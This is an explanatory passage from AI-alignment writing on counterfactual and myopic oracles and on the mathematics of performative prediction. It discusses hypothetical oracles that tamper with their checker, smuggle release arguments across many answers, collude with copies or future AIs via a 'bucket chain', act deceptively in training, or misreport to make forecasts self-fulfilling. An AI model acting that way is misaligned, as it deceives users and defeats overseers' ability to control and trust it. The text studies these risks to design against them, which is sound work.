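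For a performative question, this guarantee does not ensure that an answer is right when someone reads it. The oracle faces the same questions and gives the same answers in both kinds of episode, but the outcomes differ. In the simulation it answers 6 in both, and is right only when nobody reads the answer. Christiano intended a different use, where the system predicts what a human overseer would have told it to do if consulted. People want the hypothetical answer in that case, so the difference in outcomes matters much less.

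The zero reward in episodes where someone reads the answer also drew criticism. In a 2019 discussion of the design, one participant argued that a learning system would receive many zeros unrelated to the quality of its answers, and might learn slowly or learn the wrong thing. Another asked why the system shouldn't skip learning in those episodes, and the critic agreed that this would work. Even then, an oracle that answers a thousand questions and has one in a hundred answers erased learns from only about ten. The participants therefore discussed training it in advance and using the erased episodes to keep it up to date.

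In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. It plans inside a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, and gives the answer that scores best in that model, while real people read every answer. But the oracle has to learn how people respond to a blank screen without ever observing them do so. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rorke's erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies this evidence. Past episodes in which people asked about something else might also supply it, since people learned as little about the present question from those answers as they would have from a blank screen.

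### Can the oracle fool the checker?

If nobody reads an erased answer, the oracle can't raise its score by persuading anyone, but it might still raise it by interfering with the checker. Dai at first thought this impossible if the checker was secure and only computed a simple distance. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the checker is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so its output isn't causally independent of what the oracle does. If the remedy is to make the checker very hard to hack, the designer is again relying on containing a system that is trying to escape.

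Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, wouldn't optimise for hacking the checker. An oracle that gave itself a perfect score would stop receiving updates, but so would one that tampered with its training in any other way. He thought the problem belonged under inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on.

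This led Dai to distinguish an oracle that tries to make its answer close to the truth from one that tries to make the checker display a good score. Tests in training cannot tell the two apart unless a hack occurs, because they otherwise behave identically. Dai then noticed that even the first kind could break out of its box and change the truth to match its answer, for instance by altering the company's profit. A designer wants an oracle that minimises the distance between its answer and the truth while acting as if it had no influence on the truth, even if it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to the post saying that he had changed his mind.

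I_E removes the oracle's most obvious reason to manipulate people, but the design still depends on the oracle ignoring any influence it has other than through a reader, much as Fallenstein's machine on the Moon had to ignore its own effects. In the 2019 discussion, a critic complained that the proposal relied on out-engineering a superintelligence, and asked for an insight that would make the system less inclined to work against its users. The erasure gives the oracle less reason to manipulate readers, but no less reason to tamper with the checker. People also can't inspect an erased answer for signs of tampering during the episode, because nobody may look at it until the checker has scored it.

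### What people do when the answer is missing

Every answer the oracle gives predicts what would happen if that answer were erased before anyone read it. If erasures happen once in a million questions, Alice may be so surprised by one that she halts her plans and spends the week investigating. The oracle would then accurately predict the results of that week, and its answers to a million other users would describe the same odd scenario. More frequent erasures would make people treat them as routine, but would also leave more questions unanswered.

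If the device erases the first answer, she might also put the question about the company to a second oracle. Suppose people react to that answer as they would have reacted to the first, so the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × (the second answer). If the second oracle reasons in the same way, and its users also have a replacement to consult when its answer is erased, the only answer that is accurate for both oracles is 10.5. This is the self-consistent prediction again, even though each oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

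A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* proposed that the oracle assume all its future answers will also go unread, so that Alice could safely repeat her question. Armstrong replied that the answers would then describe a world in which every attempt failed. If each answer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and would probably lead to "very frustrated behaviours from Alice". He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid her to ask again. Holtman's version has the same weakness, since people in the modelled world may also turn to a second oracle when their screen is blank.

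Alice can follow this rule and still fail because of other people's oracles. A commenter under Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market and erase its answers at independently chosen random times. When one group erases an answer, people still read the others. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that the other oracles have influenced, and together they may come to make manipulative predictions. With two oracles and the company's formula, an oracle that starts at 6 would learn to answer 7.8, the other would learn 8.88 from that, and both would approach 10.5. The groups could prevent this by using the same random numbers, so that they all erase their answers at the same times, but competing traders have little reason to cooperate.

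### An answer about a different world

Suppose every precaution works. Alice asks what the company will earn, and the oracle answers 6, which is what the company would have earned if she had not seen the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone reads the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". Alice could correct it if she knew how people react to forecasts. In the simulation, she would multiply it by 1.3 and get 7.8. But people's reactions are often the hardest thing to predict, and the oracle's answer contains no information about them.

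Heitzig would have the oracle answer with a set of values instead of a single number. The set must remain correct however a reader narrows it down, and the oracle must report the smallest such set, so it can't favour one self-fulfilling value over another. In simple cases the set is an interval from the value without any information to the value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast, which for the company would be 6 to 10.5. This answer honestly reflects the forecast's effect, but it is much vaguer for Alice.

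*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own published predictions, treating each prediction as something set from outside. Training does not reward the predictor for those effects. When several predictions would each come true if published, a separate part of the system chooses among them by criteria that people can audit.

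For some questions, though, Alice wants to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman points out that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that prove false because people act on them. In the Covid-19 example, where any single forecast proves wrong once policy makers read it, a counterfactual oracle would predict many cases, because nobody imposes distancing without a forecast. Policy makers who read this forecast would impose distancing and keep cases low, so it would be useful even though it was wrong about what followed.

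To find other uses, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions in *Contest* (2019). He conceded that a counterfactual answer might mean nothing real to its readers, but gave an example of a useful one. Suppose a funder must choose among a million research projects. She commits to funding two teams at random if the device erases the answer, and to comparing their results after a year. She then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. The device rarely erases the answer, but when it does, she must carry out the random funding. Otherwise she gets the oracle's judgement without waiting a year.

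According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020), the best proposals for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work, and Dai won the $350 prize. One of his entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum if nobody saw its answer. Researchers could then read their own future work early. Whenever the device erases the prediction, people still write the posts, so the checker can compare the prediction with them. Dai noted that if a learned model measured the similarity, the oracle might produce text that attacked that model.

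Another contestant, writing as cousin_it, proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message you would send to your past self after a week without its answer, then found a flaw in the proposal. If a hostile AI appeared during that week, it could write the message. The oracle would predict that text, and people would read it if the answer was not erased. Oracles with overlapping periods could pass such messages back step by step, perhaps from decades ahead. cousin_it won $150 for the flaw, which Armstrong called the "bucket chain".

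Cousin_it at first concluded that nobody should use oracles capable of giving long answers. Dai thought this too absolute, partly because the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in another, where its message would be read. A partial fix from the discussion is for people to stop using oracles for a week whenever the device erases a one-week prediction. No message can then travel back more than a week, but an AI that arises within that week could still send one.

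### One question at a time

All of this assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the present question, a property called episodic myopia. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked what would stop the oracle from answering every question with the same message persuading Alice to release it. The device would eventually fail to erase one, Alice would read it, and the oracle could then give itself as much reward as it liked. Armstrong replied that an episode in which Alice reads the answer ends before she reads it, with the reward already fixed at zero. An oracle that wants only that episode's reward therefore gains nothing from what she does next. But the formula I_E · S(F, o) does not deter an oracle that wants reward in later episodes, which could gain a great deal if Alice released it.

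Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies on the same assumption. People read all its answers, but it must choose each one from a short list. In the funding example, the oracle names a team and the funder picks a rival at random. A year later, the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges that the team it named has done better. That team may do better partly because the oracle named it, so the answer can still influence its own accuracy. The list limits the damage because a choice among a thousand options conveys only about ten bits of information, far too few to argue for the oracle's release.

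An oracle that cared about later rewards could spread such an argument over many answers. Ten thousand answers would convey about 100,000 bits, enough for several pages of text. Two oracles could also collude by each supplying part of a dangerous message, if Alice waited for both before acting on either. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that Alice can break into small parts, so she can verify each answer independently before asking for the next. In the contest, Dai and another contestant shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai proposed having the oracle predict crime, and the other contestant suggested having it criticise plans.

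Even an oracle that wants only the current episode's reward might see a reason to manipulate. Another commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined one that reasons about earlier oracles like itself. If it chooses a message that would free all oracles, then similar oracles have probably made the same choice, and one of them may already have succeeded. Its choice would therefore be evidence that it will be released before the episode ends, even though the choice wouldn't cause the release. An oracle that judges its options only by what they cause would ignore this evidence, but episodic reward alone doesn't guarantee that an oracle will reason this way.

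One reader asked whether Armstrong was simply assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory make it episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes too if it needs training. Even with an episodic reward, a trained oracle may generalise in ways the designers didn't intend, because many policies can fit the same training data equally well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* applies this point to oracles trained on historical records. It describes several aspects of an oracle's behaviour that such training doesn't determine, the first being whether the oracle predicts the real world or a counterfactual one.

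## What it means for a predictor to be myopic

The word "myopic", or short-sighted, has at least three senses when applied to a predictor. In the economics of forecasting, a myopic forecaster ignores its later chances to report. In AI alignment, the word usually means episodic myopia, which is caring only about the score for the present question. Some alignment writers also want it to cover consequence-blindness, where the predictor chooses its report without considering how the report changes the outcome. A predictor can have one of these properties without the others, and an oracle that is myopic in only one sense may still misreport.

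Any kind of myopic predictor can still forecast the distant future. An oracle that forecasts the climate of 2100 is episodically myopic as long as it optimizes only its score for that forecast. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for keeping AI agents open to correction that depends on the same distinction between how far ahead a system forecasts and what it optimizes. The agents "myopically optimize" a prediction of how well their original goal would be served, so they optimize only the next score, although that score is itself a forecast.

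### Forecasters who save information for later

Stock-market analysts revise their forecasts of a company's earnings several times before the company announces them. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that forecasters who make repeated predictions like this can profit by hiding what they know, even under a proper scoring rule. In Ban's model, a market scoring rule pays each forecaster the score of the new prediction minus the score of the one it replaced.

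In Ban's example, an expert and the public try to predict a number x, which becomes known on Wednesday. Every signal about x is wrong by the same unknown amount, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Two signals with different values reveal x, because it lies halfway between them. The expert gets a private signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday.

If the expert announces the Sunday signal, there is a 0.5 chance that Monday's signal will differ from it, in which case everyone will know x and the expert will have nothing to add. If the expert says nothing on Sunday, the public has only one signal on Monday and can't work out x. By Tuesday the expert has seen all three signals, and there is a 0.75 chance that they are not all the same and the expert can be the one to announce x. If the expert tells the truth on Sunday, that chance is only 0.25, since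 Monday's signal would have to match Sunday's and Tuesday's would have to differ. Ban concludes that under the logarithmic score, and almost every other rule, the expert should not tell the truth on Sunday, although a myopic expert would.

Ban proves a more general result for an expert who reports both before and after a rival. Each payment is a difference between successive scores, so the three payments add up to the improvement from the starting prediction to the final one. If the expert's last report uses everything that both of them know, the first report can't change that total, only how much of it goes to the rival. The expert will therefore start honestly only if an honest first report minimizes the rival's gain.

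When a forecaster can report more than once, whether an honest first report is best depends on the scoring rule. If the signals follow normal distributions, an honest first report is best under the logarithmic score when the two forecasters' signals are not too strongly correlated, but it is never best under the Brier score. Both rules are strictly proper, so we can't predict from propriety alone how such a forecaster will behave.

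Ban considers three fixes. Giving every forecaster the score of the final prediction makes them all want it to be accurate, but they have no reason to hurry, and people who know nothing are rewarded too. Giving each forecaster only their lowest score discourages them from reporting twice, so some may report before all their information has arrived. Ban prefers to shrink the scores of later reports, which discourages waiting. A steep enough discount restores honest and prompt reports except when the signals are perfectly correlated, and Ban says the Sunday example is one such exception.

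This use of "myopic" was already established. The conference version of *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* cites a 2008 paper by Dimitrov and Sami called "Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets". In all this work, forecasters can't change the event they are predicting. They gain by controlling what other people know, whereas an oracle might also control what people ask next or what happens.

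### How the word entered AI alignment

Alignment researchers began using the word in 2019 to address a different worry. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) looked for a safety property that an inspector could verify by examining a trained model's internals. One danger was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model has a reason to do this only if it cares about what happens later. Hubinger therefore suggested a myopic agent, which considers only "how best to answer the single question that you give to it".

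Hubinger compared this property to a stop gradient, an analogy he credited to Scott Garrabrant. In machine learning, a stop gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as fixed when calculating how to improve a system. Hubinger thought that agents with this kind of restriction might be fairly common, because beliefs already work that way. When an agent finds that its beliefs about the world are wrong, it revises them rather than changing the world to match.

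Two readers objected that myopia had "the wrong shape". Alex Turner thought it would be better to penalise a model for gaining power, because power makes later betrayal attractive. Abram Demski pointed out that a system with a horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in the first half second if that helped it in the next. A short horizon therefore makes a system safe only if the system can't do terrible harm within that time. Hubinger replied to Turner that myopia could even make some systems more useful. If a model trained to imitate a person who consults it looked ahead, it might give that person a blank answer, because someone who gets no help is easier to predict.

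Demski developed the idea in a post called *Partial Agency*, which begins with the observation that Hubinger's "myopia", Garrabrant's "stop-gradients" and Demski's own "directionality" seem to describe the same phenomenon. In each case, an agent improves its results through some channels but not others, even though using the others would also help. Demski called this partial agency, in contrast to full agency, where an agent uses every channel it has.

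The equation for a Nash equilibrium, a* = argmax f(a, a*), shows what Garrabrant's term means. A player's strategy affects its payoff both through the player's own moves and through opponents who know the strategy and respond to it. The player chooses its moves to maximize its payoff while treating the opponents' responses as fixed. Fallenstein's self-consistent prediction has the same form, with the prediction in place of the strategy.

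"Directionality" is a better name than "myopia" for the rule that beliefs should move towards the facts, and not the facts towards the beliefs. "Myopia" better fits repeated games such as chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight can make others swerve, but training that rewards each round separately gives no credit for building that reputation.

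Demski had long assumed that capable agents would tend towards full agency, and that attempts to prevent this would probably fail. He reconsidered when he thought about prediction, where people seem to want a partial agent. Someone who asks for a forecast wants the forecaster to fit its forecast to the world, and would be alarmed if it changed the world to make the forecast come true.

The three words are not equivalent. Wei Dai, whose worries about tampering with a counterfactual oracle's checker also apply here, commented that a model could ignore all future questions and still manipulate the current one, for instance by overwriting the stored answer that its output is compared with. Demski agreed and wrote that myopia might be the weaker condition.

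### Demski's attempts at a definition

Demski tried to make the idea precise in the rest of the *Partial Agency* sequence (2019). He used "absolute myopia" for the narrow case where each output is chosen only for the very next reward. For the broader idea, he proposed listing how much weight the agent gives each reward when making each decision. Under absolute myopia, an oracle choosing an answer gives weight 1 to that answer's score and 0 to all the others. An oracle that maximizes its total score over a fixed series of questions gives every score the same weight for every answer. Demski called an objective myopic if its weights depend on which decision the agent is making, so that the agent's decisions can work against one another.

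A myopic predictor can still remember past data. For example, a system that predicts a sequence one item at a time may use everything it has seen so far while trying only to predict the next item correctly.

He also described myopia as a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make some scores better and none worse. Suppose an oracle answers two questions separately, each about an event with an even chance. It can lead users to make either event certain to happen by shading its report on the other 0.2 away from its belief. Shading lowers the Brier score on the shaded question by 0.04, and certainty raises the score on the other by 0.25. If the oracle shades both reports, each scores −0.04 instead of −0.25. An oracle with absolute myopia shades neither, because shading an answer lowers that answer's score and raises only the other's. A person who wants honest answers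 would hope for the oracle to pass up this gain.

Demski was not satisfied with either version. The weighted version can't exclude an oracle that chooses a self-fulfilling prophecy, because that oracle gets its high score on the question it is answering. The Pareto version can cover this case, but it is so broad that we learn little from it about what a myopic agent is trying to do.

Hubinger commented that even absolute myopia was weaker than he wanted. An agent's objective might concern the state of the world, its own experience or its output, and he hoped for one that concerned only the output. Demski answered that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by rating each output by its expected results. Hubinger agreed and narrowed his proposal to objectives under which an output's score doesn't depend on its consequences. This is close to consequence-blindness, and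 he conceded that a predictor with such an objective might still produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

Another reader complained that the post had left them more confused about myopia. About five months later, Demski replied that he had been using the word to focus attention on something he couldn't yet define, and that all his definitions were too hasty. His later *Myopia Mythology* still describes myopia as a cluster of things. A model of the world is a central example because it tries to answer each question on its own. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, avoids some of the vagueness by singling out "time-limited" myopia, where the agent gives no weight to later reward.

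Demski also conjectured that no training method can produce full agency, meaning a system that eventually learns to take every Pareto improvement. One commenter offered evolutionary algorithms as a counterexample. These algorithms keep the best-performing versions of a system, so a version that sacrifices accuracy now to make later questions easier might seem to have an advantage. Demski answered that competing versions would face the same easy questions without having sacrificed accuracy. The commenter withdrew the argument in November 2019.

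The conjecture survived that objection, but Demski didn't believe it with high probability. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he suggested that a system can learn to act only with the help of predictions, and that relying on predictions always leads to some myopia. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that REINFORCE, a standard method that strengthens the actions that came before a reward, was a plausible counterexample to the claim that learning to act requires a predictive model.

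### The honesty argument, premise by premise

We can see which kind of myopia an honest oracle needs by writing out the argument for honesty under a strictly proper scoring rule:

1. The predictor chooses the report with the highest expected score.
2. It counts only the score for the present question (episodic myopia).
3. It treats the probability of the outcome as independent of its report (consequence-blindness).
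4. Therefore, it reports its belief.

The conclusion follows because the premises make the predictor's choice the same as the one in the original proof, where the belief q stays fixed while the report p varies. If any premise fails, the predictor may have a reason to misreport.

The first case is a predictor that tries to win a contest rather than maximize its expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) studies contests in which the highest total Brier score wins. Suppose there are two contestants and one event. One contestant knows that the event has a 0.3 probability. The other knows nothing, and does best by reporting 0 or 1 at random. If the informed contestant honestly reports 0.3, it loses whenever its rival guesses right, which is half the time. If it reports 0, it ties when the rival also reports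 0, and otherwise wins with probability 0.7. With ties broken at random, its overall chance of winning is 0.6.

Monroe and colleagues show that this problem need not fade as the number of events grows. Many people have assumed that it does, and they quote Aldous as writing that honesty is best in the long run. Suppose a contestant knows that each event has a 0.9 chance of going a particular way, while all its rivals report 0.5 for every event. If it honestly reports 0.9, it beats them only if more than 70% of the events go the likely way. If it reports 0.7, it needs only 60%. Reporting 0.7 lowers its expected score but makes it more likely to beat them. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more events, moving to 0.7 is strictly better than staying close to 0.9 when the others report almost honestly. They also find conditions under which two contestants will be nearly honest, chiefly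 that each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's reports.

A predictor can also be honest without maximising its score. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes one that simply states its probabilities. Suppose that a reported probability of either 0.8 or 0.3 would be accurate once people read it. An oracle that maximises its expected Brier score prefers 0.8, which has an expected score of −0.16, compared with −0.21 for 0.3. An oracle that simply states its probabilities has no preference between the two, so something else must determine which one it reports.

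Suppose the predictor maximises its total expected score over today and tomorrow. It assigns rain a probability of 0.7, and its forecast can't affect the weather. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers its expected score today by 0.04. But if people read 0.9, they will ask tomorrow about something that is already certain, for a score of 0. If they read 0.7, they will ask about a coin toss, for an expected score of −0.25. Over the two days, the expected total is −0.21 − 0.25 = −0.46 for the honest report and −0.25 + 0 = −0.25 for the false one, so the predictor misreports the chance of rain to get an easier question.

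Giving future scores only a small weight doesn't remove this incentive. The false report increases the oracle's weighted total score whenever tomorrow's score has more than 0.16 times the weight of today's, since 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. If each later score has a weight of only 0.01, the false report still increases the total when it makes more than sixteen later questions easy. If the chance of getting the easy question rises smoothly with the report, any positive weight on later scores distorts the answer at least slightly.

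An oracle that looks ahead also responds to features of the score that don't matter within a single question. For example, adding 1 to every Brier score doesn't change which report is best. Without the extra point, an uncertain question always has a negative expected score, so the oracle would prefer that people stopped asking such questions. With it, an honest answer to even a coin toss scores 0.75, so the oracle would want as many questions as it could get. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes how an oracle that minimises its total inaccuracy avoids questions, while one that maximises its total accuracy seeks a rapid stream of them, preferably easy.

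Finally, suppose the oracle cares only about its present score but considers how its report influences the outcome. The struggling company's chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.5p after a report of p, so the oracle reports 1 instead of the honest 0.6. It would do so even if this were its last question, because the whole gain comes from the present outcome. Episodic myopia therefore isn't enough for honesty when people act on the forecast.

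Measuring the horizon in time instead of questions doesn't help much. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle that cares only about the next short stretch of time. If it values having good predictions that are not yet settled, it can immediately influence how good they look, however short the stretch. If it values only predictions that are settled within the stretch, it may not have time to manipulate anything, but it also has no reason to predict anything further ahead.

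The post also distinguishes an oracle that aims for the best expected score at the time it answers from one that aims for its answer to turn out to be right. If the company's fate were still undecided when people next consulted the oracle, the second kind would have an incentive to use its new answer to make the old one come true.

### Factual and counterfactual oracles

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* introduced the term "consequence-blind" for an oracle that ignores every effect of its predictions, including effects on later questions. An oracle that is consequence-blind in this broad sense is therefore also episodically myopic. The two properties must be treated separately in the honesty argument and in a comparison with counterfactual oracles.

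A factual oracle, unlike a counterfactual one, predicts what will really happen. Suppose a company would have a 0.5 chance of survival if nobody read a forecast.

| Oracle | Wants only the present score | Also wants later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, allows for its influence on the company | Reports 1 to make the outcome more predictable | May also choose its report to bring easier questions |
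| Factual, ignores its influence on the company | Has no motive to move the company's chances | May misreport to bring easier questions |
| Counterfactual, in a world it can't influence | Reports 0.5 | May move away from 0.5 to bring easier questions |

A counterfactual oracle may still be optimizing for its later scores, which is easy to overlook. It forecasts an imaginary world, but real people read its forecasts, so it can choose forecasts that influence what those people ask next. The post compares such an oracle to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight and gives the answer that will impress their friends, even though they know the fight is fictional. Counterfactual prediction adds safety only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

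Designers could try to get that blindness in two ways. They could score the oracle on the imaginary world while letting it know about the real one, as they do when they train it on randomly erased answers. Or they could try to build an oracle that doesn't know anyone will read its answers. According to the post, ignorance is safer, because an oracle can't plan to use an influence it doesn't know it has. But ignorance is much harder to achieve and may make the oracle's predictions worse. The designers would have to remove every clue that its answers will be read from the training data, and the oracle might infer its own existence even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

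A factual oracle that ignores its own influence would model the computer it runs on without recognising that computer as itself. To predict the computer's output, the oracle might simulate the computer, and that simulation would contain another simulation, and so on. The oracle's final prediction would depend on how this regress stops.

One proposal is to replace the oracle with a simpler stand-in wherever it would appear in its own model of the world. If the stand-in always forecasts 0.5 for the company, the oracle reports 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. People then read 0.55, which makes the true chance 0.575. The report is slightly wrong, but the oracle cannot choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. The danger then lies in the choice of stand-in, which the oracle must not control.

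A more drastic option is to have the oracle predict a counterfactual world in which it doesn't exist, though people there might build another one. A designer could stipulate that oracles are impossible there, but the forecasts would then describe a world very unlike ours. According to the post, they might still contain useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle for such a world either, because no real question is ever settled in it. One reader proposed a milder stipulation, under which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, and the imagined world would be closer to the real one.

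### When the report is evidence

The third premise of the honesty argument requires the oracle to treat the outcome as independent of its report. This is stronger than requiring it to believe that the report doesn't cause the outcome, because a report can also be evidence about things it doesn't affect. For example, a commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that took its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles had already done. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses "acausal" for oracles that reason this way and "causal" for those that consider only the effects of their reports.

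Suppose two copies of the oracle answer the two questions for which the report on each can settle the other's event. Neither copy sees the other's report, and each maximizes only its own score. A causal copy reports honestly, because shading would lower its own score by 0.04 and help only the other copy. An acausal copy takes into account that the other copy runs the same program and will probably make the same choice. If it shades its report, the other copy has probably shaded too, which makes its own event almost certain to happen. If it reports honestly, its own event probably still has an even chance. When the copies are certain to match, shading scores −0.04 and honesty scores −0.25. When a match is less certain, shading is still better if the oracle assigns more than a 58% probability to the other copy doing the same.

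Both copies are episodically myopic and neither causally affects the event it forecasts, yet they misreport. They take the same Pareto improvement that an oracle with absolute myopia was supposed to refuse. Demski had noticed this problem with his own definitions. If an agent reasons in a way that allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among its separate decisions can restore full agency, and the differences between myopic and non-myopic objectives disappear.

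According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an acausal oracle is especially likely to behave like this if it expects more questions before the first one is settled, because its later answers can then help its earlier ones score well. Causal oracles would probably manipulate more openly, according to the post, through self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments, and acausal ones more subtly, by cooperating with their past and future copies. The post argues that an oracle would have neither motive only if it followed a "lonely" causal decision theory. Such an oracle would ignore what its choice reveals about its copies, because it is causal, and its influence on other agents, because it is lonely. A prediction can affect the world only through other agents.

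An agent that is unsure which situation it is in can reach a similar result. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers agents whose actions might be swapped with one another's. If a swap is likely enough, an agent that cheats its partner is in effect cheating itself, so even a selfish agent cooperates. The post compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it. Similarly, a model might care only about the reward in its actual situation but be unable to tell whether it is still in training. It might then behave deceptively because of what it would gain if it were already in use.

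A reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* asked why anyone discussed such exotic decision rules, when oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the post's writers replied that myopia was more likely than not under the training they had described, but that nothing in the training pushed towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it. Guaranteeing myopia would still not settle how the oracle reasons about its copies.

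## How far a score-maximising report departs from belief

An oracle that cares only about its present score will still misreport if it takes account of how its report changes the outcome. The size of the misreport depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly people react to forecasts. In work presented at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Oesterheld and colleagues studied an oracle that knows the response function f and picks the report with the highest expected score. (Some training procedures settle on fixed points instead, so the results don't apply to every oracle.)

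### Every report creates a stake

Under any proper rule, the score for a report p if the event happens, minus the score if it doesn't, is G′(p), the slope of the rule's curve at p. Under the Brier score this difference is 2p − 1, or 0.4 for a report of 0.7, so an oracle that reports 0.7 has in effect bet on the event. This is harmless if the oracle can't affect the event, but an oracle that can may give up some accuracy to improve its chance of winning the bet.

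We can work out how much accuracy it gives up. With q = f(p), the expected score is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). As the report rises, this changes at the rate

G′(p)f′(p) − G″(p)(p − f(p)).

Here f′ is the slope of the response function, and G″ is the curvature of G, the rate at which its slope changes. The first term is the gain from influencing the event: the oracle's stake times the increase in the event's probability. The second is the cost of overstating, which grows with the size of the overstatement and with the curvature. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, gain and cost balance there, so

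p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − 0.5). If a higher reported probability makes the event more likely, the oracle reports a probability further from one half than it believes. The exaggeration is greater when the oracle has more influence on the event and when the report is further from one half.

A simple response function shows the sizes involved. Let f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), so that p* is the honest report and the event's probability moves by α for each unit the report moves. For α below 0.5, the balance gives

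p = p* + α(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2α),

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the honest report is 0.7. The figures below follow from the formula, rounded to three places.

| Influence α | Best report | True chance after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
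| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

At α = 0.2, misreporting raises the oracle's expected score only from −0.21 to about −0.207. At α = 0.4, the oracle reports certainty in an event that has an 18% chance of not happening, and its expected score rises to −0.18. For the struggling company, whose chance of survival was 0.3 + 0.5p, α is 0.5. At that value the expected score is linear in the report, which is why the oracle reported 1. With still more influence the oracle keeps reporting 1, but the error shrinks because the event's probability follows the report more closely.

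If people react against a forecast, α is negative and the oracle understates the chance of the event. If α = −0.2 and the honest report would be 0.7, the oracle reports about 0.671, and the true chance is then about 0.706.

### Why the honest report is almost never the best

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. They show in Proposition 1 that for any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p*, but for which some other report has a higher expected score. The function can even be one where the event's probability always moves by less than the report does.

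The proof starts from α = 1, where whatever probability the oracle states becomes the true one. Every report p is then honest and has an expected score of G(p). Because G is strictly convex, it has no peak between its ends, so some other report p′ scores higher than p*. If α is slightly below 1, every report except p* is slightly inaccurate, so p* is the only fixed point. But the expected score of p′ has hardly changed, and it still exceeds that of p* if α is close enough to 1. In the table's last row, for example, a report of 1 scores −0.03 and the honest report scores −0.21.

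This proof relies on an oracle with almost total influence, but the balance condition shows that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. If an honest report is also the best one, then p − f(p) is zero, so f′(p) · G′(p) must be zero too. Either the report has no marginal influence at that point, or the curve G is level there, which for the Brier score happens only at 0.5. Either would be a coincidence. Theorem 2 makes this precise for any number of outcomes. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any exact value for the function or its slope, then with probability 1 no report strictly between the extremes is both honest and best.

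"Almost never" depends on that assumption about the draw. The assumption gives a constant response function probability zero, although this is the normal case for a weatherman, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. The theorem therefore applies to questions on which forecasts have some influence. It also excludes reports of 0 and 1, which can be both honest and score-maximising. If predicting that a company will survive makes its survival certain, that prediction is accurate and gets a perfect score. The theorem doesn't give the size of the misreport, which may be too small to matter when the forecast's influence is weak.

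### A limit on the error

The balance condition also limits the error. When the best report lies between 0 and 1, the error equals the size of f′ · G′/G″. When the best report is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller but not larger, because the oracle could then raise its expected score by moving its report back towards the truth. For the Brier score, the error is therefore at most α times the distance of the report from one half. In the table's second row, the limit is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which equals the error. At α = 0.4, the limit is 0.2 and the error is 0.18.

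Every report is within 0.5 of one half, so the Brier error can never exceed α/2. An oracle can reach this limit. For example, if the honest report is 0.875 and α is 0.2, the oracle reports 1 and the true chance is 0.9, an error of 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues searched numerically over all positions of the fixed point and found that the error can reach the limit for every α up to 0.5.

Their Theorem 3 extends the limit to any number of outcomes. The curve G becomes a surface over all possible lists of probabilities, and the error becomes the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists. With two outcomes, this distance is √2 times the gap in either probability, so 0.053 becomes 0.075. Let L be the most that the true probabilities can move for each unit the report moves. The error is then at most L times the steepness of the surface at the report, divided by the surface's smallest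 curvature there. For the Brier score, this limit equals L times the distance between the report and a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability, which is at most about 0.71L with two outcomes and 0.89L with five.

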